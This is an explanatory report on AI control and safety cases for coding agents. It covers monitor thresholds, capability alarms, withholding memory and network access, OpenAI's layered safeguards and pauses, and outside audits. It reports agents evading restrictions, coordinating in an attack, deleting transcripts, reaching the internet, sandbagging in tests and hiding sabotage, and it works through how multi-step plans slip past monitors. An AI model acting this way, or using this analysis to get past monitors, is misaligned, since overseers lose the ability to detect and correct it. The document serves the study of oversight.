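Suppose the reviewing model gives every change a suspicion score, and the company sets the cut-off so that the old agent triggers about 50 alerts a day, which is as many as the engineers have time to examine. A new agent writes in a different style, and the alerts jump to 200. If the company raises the cut-off until there are 50 again, the reviewer will pass changes that it would have held back a week earlier. If the new agent's work instead looks cleaner and the alerts fall to ten, the problem is harder to notice, because the engineers may take the drop as good news.

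The company may need a stronger monitor as well as updated rules and a new cut-off. METR's February progress report (2026) describes experiments in which a monitor's accuracy in detecting an agent's hidden side task depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower kind of decline. Over months, exceptions to permissions pile up, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision seems sensible, but a rule against covert coordination will catch nothing as long as copies of the agent cannot coordinate. A company that deletes its unused rules will tend to delete the ones that guard against abilities its agent has not yet acquired.

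The feedback may arrive late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI's reviews of internal coding sessions came about 30 minutes after a session ended, and that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. A company could merge a harmful change before anyone saw the warning. Carlucci and colleagues want the company to detect any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. But they found no named role in the public documents with the authority to scale back a deployment, though they did find one that could expand a deployment before an audit was complete.

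These failures are possible, but the researchers did not observe them. They had no access to a real company's operations, and a careful developer might retune its monitors before every replacement. They also assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards, whereas a control argument assumes that the agent is. An agent that knew about the gap could wait until the next upgrade to act.

### Scheduled tests, limited use and incidents

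A developer can discover that a skill limit has disappeared by testing on a schedule, by letting a few people use the model under close monitoring, or by investigating something that went wrong. (For an imposed restriction, the best source is a record of who changed the agent's permissions.)

| Source of evidence | When the developer learns | What it can miss | Margin it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
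| Scheduled tests | At the next round, plus the time to analyze results | Abilities that testers didn't bring out or the model held back | Room for growth between rounds and for weak elicitation |
| Limited monitored use | Days or weeks after the model arrives | Rare actions and those the monitor doesn't recognize | Access so narrow that a missed action does tolerable damage |
| Incidents | After the model has acted | Harm that looks like an honest mistake | Damage that the developer can stop and repair |

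Scheduled tests are the only one of these that can give a warning before the model does any real work. To use them safely, the company has to set its alarm well below the level at which the safety case fails. Suppose the case holds as long as the agent can't complete plans that would take an engineer 40 hours. The company tests every three months and needs another month to respond, so it has to allow for four months of growth. It also suspects that a better harness could extend the agent's reach by half. With a doubling time of four months, the alarm should be at

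40 / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 13 hours

At twice the pace, the alarm should be set at about 7 hours. A low alarm is also easier to check, because METR's tasks measure time horizons of 7 hours much better than those of 40. But the best models had passed both levels by March 2026, so a company using one of them could no longer rely on this limit.

Limited use avoids some of these problems, because the agent does real work for real people and nobody has to design the right test. OpenAI discovered through limited use in 2026 that its long-running model kept trying to get around restrictions, which its tests had missed. But a limited trial can easily miss rare behavior. If the agent does something seriously harmful in one session out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of including a case. The company would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of catching one, or 60,000 if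 the monitor recognized only half of such cases, and a trial that large is hardly limited.

A model that waits for an important opportunity may behave perfectly throughout a trial that offers none. If the developer adds artificial ones, the trial becomes a test again, and the model may recognize it as one.

Incidents show what a model did in circumstances that the developer had not thought to test, so the developer doesn't have to guess what it might do. The attack on Hugging Face revealed more about cooperation between agents than any test had. But about ten weeks passed between the agents' first message and OpenAI's discovery of what they had done, and a developer that relies on incidents has to be sure of surviving the first one. Relying on incidents is sensible when an agent might fill a test server with junk, but not when it might permanently disable the company's backups.

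### Why one threshold can mislead

Developers often promise to take more precautions once a model's ability passes a threshold. A single threshold works badly when a model's abilities are uneven, though it is easy to announce and hard to argue around. Suppose the company scores its agent out of 100 on coding, concealment, planning and persuasion, and sets the alarm at an average of 60. An agent with scores of 90, 85, 40 and 20 averages about 59, so it doesn't trigger the alarm, although it may be well able to hide a flaw in the login system.

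A separate alarm for each ability would detect the loss of a weakness, but false alarms would be common. With ten abilities and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about 40% of testing rounds would produce at least one. If every alarm stopped all work, the developer would soon raise the thresholds. It could instead link each alarm to the safeguard that depends on the corresponding weakness. A high score for concealment would then lead to more human review of the code, and a high score for planning would require the monitor to check longer stretches of work.

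Small improvements can also add up to a large one. In the earlier example, a plan with twenty steps and a 10% chance of detection at each step escaped notice 12% of the time. Suppose the company sets an alarm for any single improvement that would raise that figure above 30%. An agent that needs only twelve steps would escape notice 28% of the time, and one that cuts the chance of detection to 6% per step would escape notice 29% of the time. Neither improvement triggers the alarm, but an agent with both would escape notice 48% of the time. The company therefore has to test the whole plan as well as the separate skills.

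A threshold is hard to apply, even to a single quantity, if nobody can measure that quantity precisely. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

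METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. It adds that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

A developer that acts only when its best estimate crosses the threshold will act too late about half the time, if its errors are as likely to be low as high. It could instead act when the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold. METR's estimate in November was 1.9, with an interval reaching 2.8, so with equally uncertain measurements, a developer watching for a twofold acceleration would act at an estimate of about 1.4. It would then sometimes act when research had hardly sped up, and it would have to accept those false alarms in advance.

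## Can developers preserve the weaknesses or replace them?

When an alarm shows that the coding agent has overcome a weakness, the company can withhold something the agent would need in order to use its new ability. Otherwise, the company has to find another reason to believe the agent is safe. Withholding is usually quicker, but most restrictions also make the agent less useful.

### What a developer can withhold

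In a survey that OpenAI published in November 2026, its researchers said what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical and covered whole agents, not single features. But if value fell in proportion to usefulness, a restriction that made agents a quarter less useful would hurt a team as much as losing a tenth of its people.

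An agent without stored memory repeats mistakes that people have already corrected, which is why customers pay for memory. The company could compromise by erasing the agent's notes at intervals. In the earlier example of a twenty-step plan, an agent that learned from its notes escaped notice 60% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent without notes. If the company erased the notes every five sessions, the agent would escape notice about 25% of the time and still remember what it needed for a short job. This estimate assumes that the agent doesn't leave the same lessons in the code.

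Copies that cannot exchange messages can't divide a large job among themselves, and they may duplicate work or make conflicting changes. The company could preserve the teamwork by routing all messages through one channel that a monitor reads, but the monitor would have more to read, and the company would still have to check that the copies had no other channel. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from.

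Limits on unattended work delay a job by more than the time the approvals take. Suppose the coding agent starts a 12-hour job at 5 p.m. It would finish at 5 a.m. if left alone. If an engineer has to approve its progress every four hours, it stops at 9 p.m. and waits until the engineer arrives at 9 a.m. It finishes at 5 p.m., 24 hours after it started, even if each approval takes only a moment. A company that pays for an agent because it can work overnight will want to remove that delay. OpenAI's long-running model instead works under a monitor that interrupts only when something looks wrong.

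Without internet access, a coding agent can't look up current documentation or download software packages. A developer can keep saved copies inside the sandbox, but these go out of date, and the agent could attack the service that supplies them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's training guidelines therefore recommend testing every service a model could touch during training, including a store of saved web pages. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. But once employees use a model for practical work, they can give it access to much more of the internet, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home.

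Giving up an architecture can cost money on every task. In some studies, for example, looped models matched standard ones with half the computing power or less. A developer that avoids them to keep reasoning readable has to charge more than its competitors or earn less, and most customers would notice only the price. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained that reading a model's chain of thought may become less effective as models do more computation without showing it.

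### Why a developer can't withhold a skill

A company can't remove an agent's skill at sabotage the way it can delete a notebook or close a network connection. Knowing what reviewers check helps an agent write changes that pass review the first time, which the company wants, but it would also help the agent hide a flaw.

Developers may be able to withhold narrower kinds of knowledge. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for research on filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data. They also call for methods to remove dangerous knowledge from published models, along with tests to check that nobody can easily train it back in. These methods might work because instructions for making a weapon are a fairly distinct body of text. Subtle sabotage, however, draws on knowledge of programming errors,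 code review and what people tend to overlook, and a model without that knowledge would be a poor programmer.

The developer could also train the agent not to use the skill. If this worked, the agent would be better behaved but just as capable, so the training would not strengthen a control argument.

The remaining option is to hold back the whole model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar for the industry on 22 November 2026. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that he wants developers to stay below a shared ceiling on capability until they can monitor models better, for example by finding an alternative to reading their reasoning. One of his suggested measures is *perplexity*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th of *N* tokens in a sample,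 then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

GPT-3.5 had a log perplexity of about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Pachocki says new abilities may appear when this figure reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they would be.

So even a ceiling that everyone respected might not preserve a particular weakness. Exame points out that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after the first stage. Developers also use different data, so they can't compare their scores directly. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures, but his essay announces no agreement between companies.

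### What OpenAI relies on at each stage

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides the company's protections into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by customers. A model has to pass a safety review before each move.

| Stage | Where the model works | Layers with the most weight |
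|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | On employees' practical work, with possible access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | On work for outside people and organizations, including on customers' own computers | Alignment and system-level controls |

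In the research stage, OpenAI restricts what a model can do inside its sandbox, runs the work on virtual machines, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It depends on these barriers because it can't yet rely on the model's alignment to prevent harm.

Barriers become less useful as models are given more access. A sandbox protects people by keeping things out of the model's reach. But an employee who wants help with Slack messages has to let the model read and send them, and the model could use that same permission to leak information. IT Home reports that at the internal stage, OpenAI concentrates on preventing models from getting around security restrictions or sending sensitive data to unauthorized destinations. Blocking rules and monitors can stop some of this, but OpenAI has to rely on the model not attempting whatever they would miss.

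This order is sensible for a company that wants to use its models, but it relies most on alignment when misconduct could do the most damage. Much of the evidence for alignment also comes from sandboxes, where the model had fewer opportunities to cause harm. Good conduct there is weaker evidence of how a model will behave when it has just gained access to a company's customer records. OpenAI still monitors models after release, though it says this covers "most" deployment settings.

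OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model during research. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. The decision is likely to take much longer, since in the September incident a person took up to 18 minutes to begin reviewing the alert. The system limits the harm that follows a warning, but someone still has to notice the problem.

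### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI has sometimes been willing to hold its models back. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

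The second pause followed the 20 September incident, in which a model reached the internet through a faulty network setting. IT Home reports that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it says needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to Brockman, the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive and reassigned the engineers to secure its systems.

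OpenAI made these sacrifices in a close race, so commercial pressure does not always override safety. But the company acted after its models had misbehaved or done badly in safety tests. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously but recognizes "a need to move faster" on security.

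The delays were also short. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 15% in that time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a month after it had planned to release the shelved model. The pauses gave engineers time to improve the safeguards but did not keep models weak for long.

A developer may still use a model on its own systems after shelving its release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that internal models increasingly help to build and monitor their successors. A developer that postpones a release but keeps using the model for this work still needs a safety case for it.

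### Can control keep pace with the models?

In a September 2026 essay about the recent incidents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra money spent on control will probably do more good than extra money spent on alignment. The essay, published on their site, AI as Normal Technology, applies the general view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. That work compares AI to technologies such as electricity rather than to a separate species.

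They do not think control is solved. They call for research on controlling more capable agents, for usable tools based on existing research, and for organizational changes so that companies adopt those tools. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with these investments. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues agree that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

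Other researchers and commentators do not expect control to work indefinitely. Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would eventually have to base their safety arguments on models' trustworthiness instead. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes control as one layer of defence but rejects it as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. He says a developer that only patches each failure as it appears is "sitting on a time bomb", but thinks it can learn from these failures if it uses them to find the underlying problem.

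The disagreement is partly about rates of improvement. Suppose a company's safeguards would hold against an agent *M* times as capable as its present one. The agent's ability doubles every *a* months, and the level of ability that the safeguards can withstand doubles every *s* months. If *s* is longer than *a*, the margin runs out after

log₂ *M* / (1/*a* − 1/*s*) months

With a fourfold margin, a four-month doubling time for the agent and a six-month doubling time for the safeguards, the company has 24 months before the agent catches up with its safeguards. (Nobody can yet measure ability and safeguards on one scale, so these figures only illustrate the argument.) If it doubled its margin by adopting existing methods, it would have 36 months. If it kept the original margin but invested enough to double its safeguards every five months instead of every six, it would have 40. The safeguards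 would hold indefinitely only if they improved as fast as the agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that companies can gain a margin by adopting known methods. Their larger claim also requires that new methods arrive as fast as models improve, and that companies adopt them before a serious failure. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They also take some comfort that the misbehaving agents were discovered while still "incompetent at hiding their traces". This comfort depends on models remaining bad at concealment, or at least on companies responding before models get better at it.

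The other side is right only if there is a level of ability at which no practical safeguard is enough. Such a level seems likely to exist for agents that need broad access to be useful, but nobody knows where it is. Researchers would also have to find convincing evidence that models are trustworthy before models reach that level. Otherwise, the failure of control would give developers a reason to avoid deploying the models rather than to trust them.

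### What could replace a lost weakness?

A stronger monitor is the most obvious replacement. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI combines probes, models that review reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents that can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should intervene. Such monitoring can compensate for an agent that has become better at long plans. But it works less well if the agent can keep its purpose out of its reasoning, and the most capable reviewers may be copies of the agent, which might cooperate with it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues add that people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system when AI does the overseeing.

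Tighter permissions depend less on reading the agent's intentions. If the coding agent has no access to the login system, its skill at hiding flaws there doesn't matter. The guidelines reported by The Indian Express also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them once they are written. That would protect the evidence from agents like those that tried to delete it in July.

Restricting an agent's permissions replaces reliance on one weakness with reliance on another, because the agent must be unable to break through the restrictions. OpenAI tests these barriers with its own strongest models, but models that fail to escape may have been stopped by the barriers or may have held back. The incident on 20 September happened after OpenAI had paused training to strengthen its systems, so even a determined effort can leave a gap. The company also loses any useful work that the withheld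 access would have allowed.

*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide evidence that doesn't rely on what the model writes. It would be especially valuable if chains of thought became unreadable. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire, an interpretability company, has agreed to place researchers at OpenAI to analyze models' internal activity.

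This evidence depends on the agent being unable to disguise its internal activity. Developers therefore have to keep these internal signals out of training, as in Anthropic's interpretability sketch. OpenAI similarly advises hiding written reasoning from automated graders. Developers also need to test whether models are gaining control over their internal signals, as GPT-6 Astra did over its chain of thought without OpenAI intending it.

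Evidence that a model behaves well would directly support an argument that it is trustworthy. Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert work against a developer's intentions. Most of these claims depend on the same weaknesses as control arguments.

| Claim | What could make the evidence misleading |
|---|---|
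| Training did not incentivize subversion | Incomplete records, or a model that learned something its rewards did not directly teach |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | A model that recognizes tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Sabotage that monitors take for honest error |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model that can plan without readable reasoning |

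Only the first claim doesn't depend on a weakness, because assessors can examine the training data and rewards without relying on how the model behaves. But finding no problems there doesn't prove that the model is trustworthy, since rewarding acceptable behavior can still produce behavior the developers didn't intend. OpenAI believes this happened in its training for teamwork.

Assessing that claim also requires broad access to training, and OpenAI and Apollo Research disagree about how much OpenAI has given. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of limiting the whole assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Chen, the assessors have access to the company's largest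 training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and can ask for more. Neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not already approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the outside assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

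Apollo can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavorable, although OpenAI may redact confidential evidence. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Outsiders would then still have to take OpenAI's word that its models are aligned, though the report would not show that the models are untrustworthy. OpenAI relies more heavily on that alignment as access widens.
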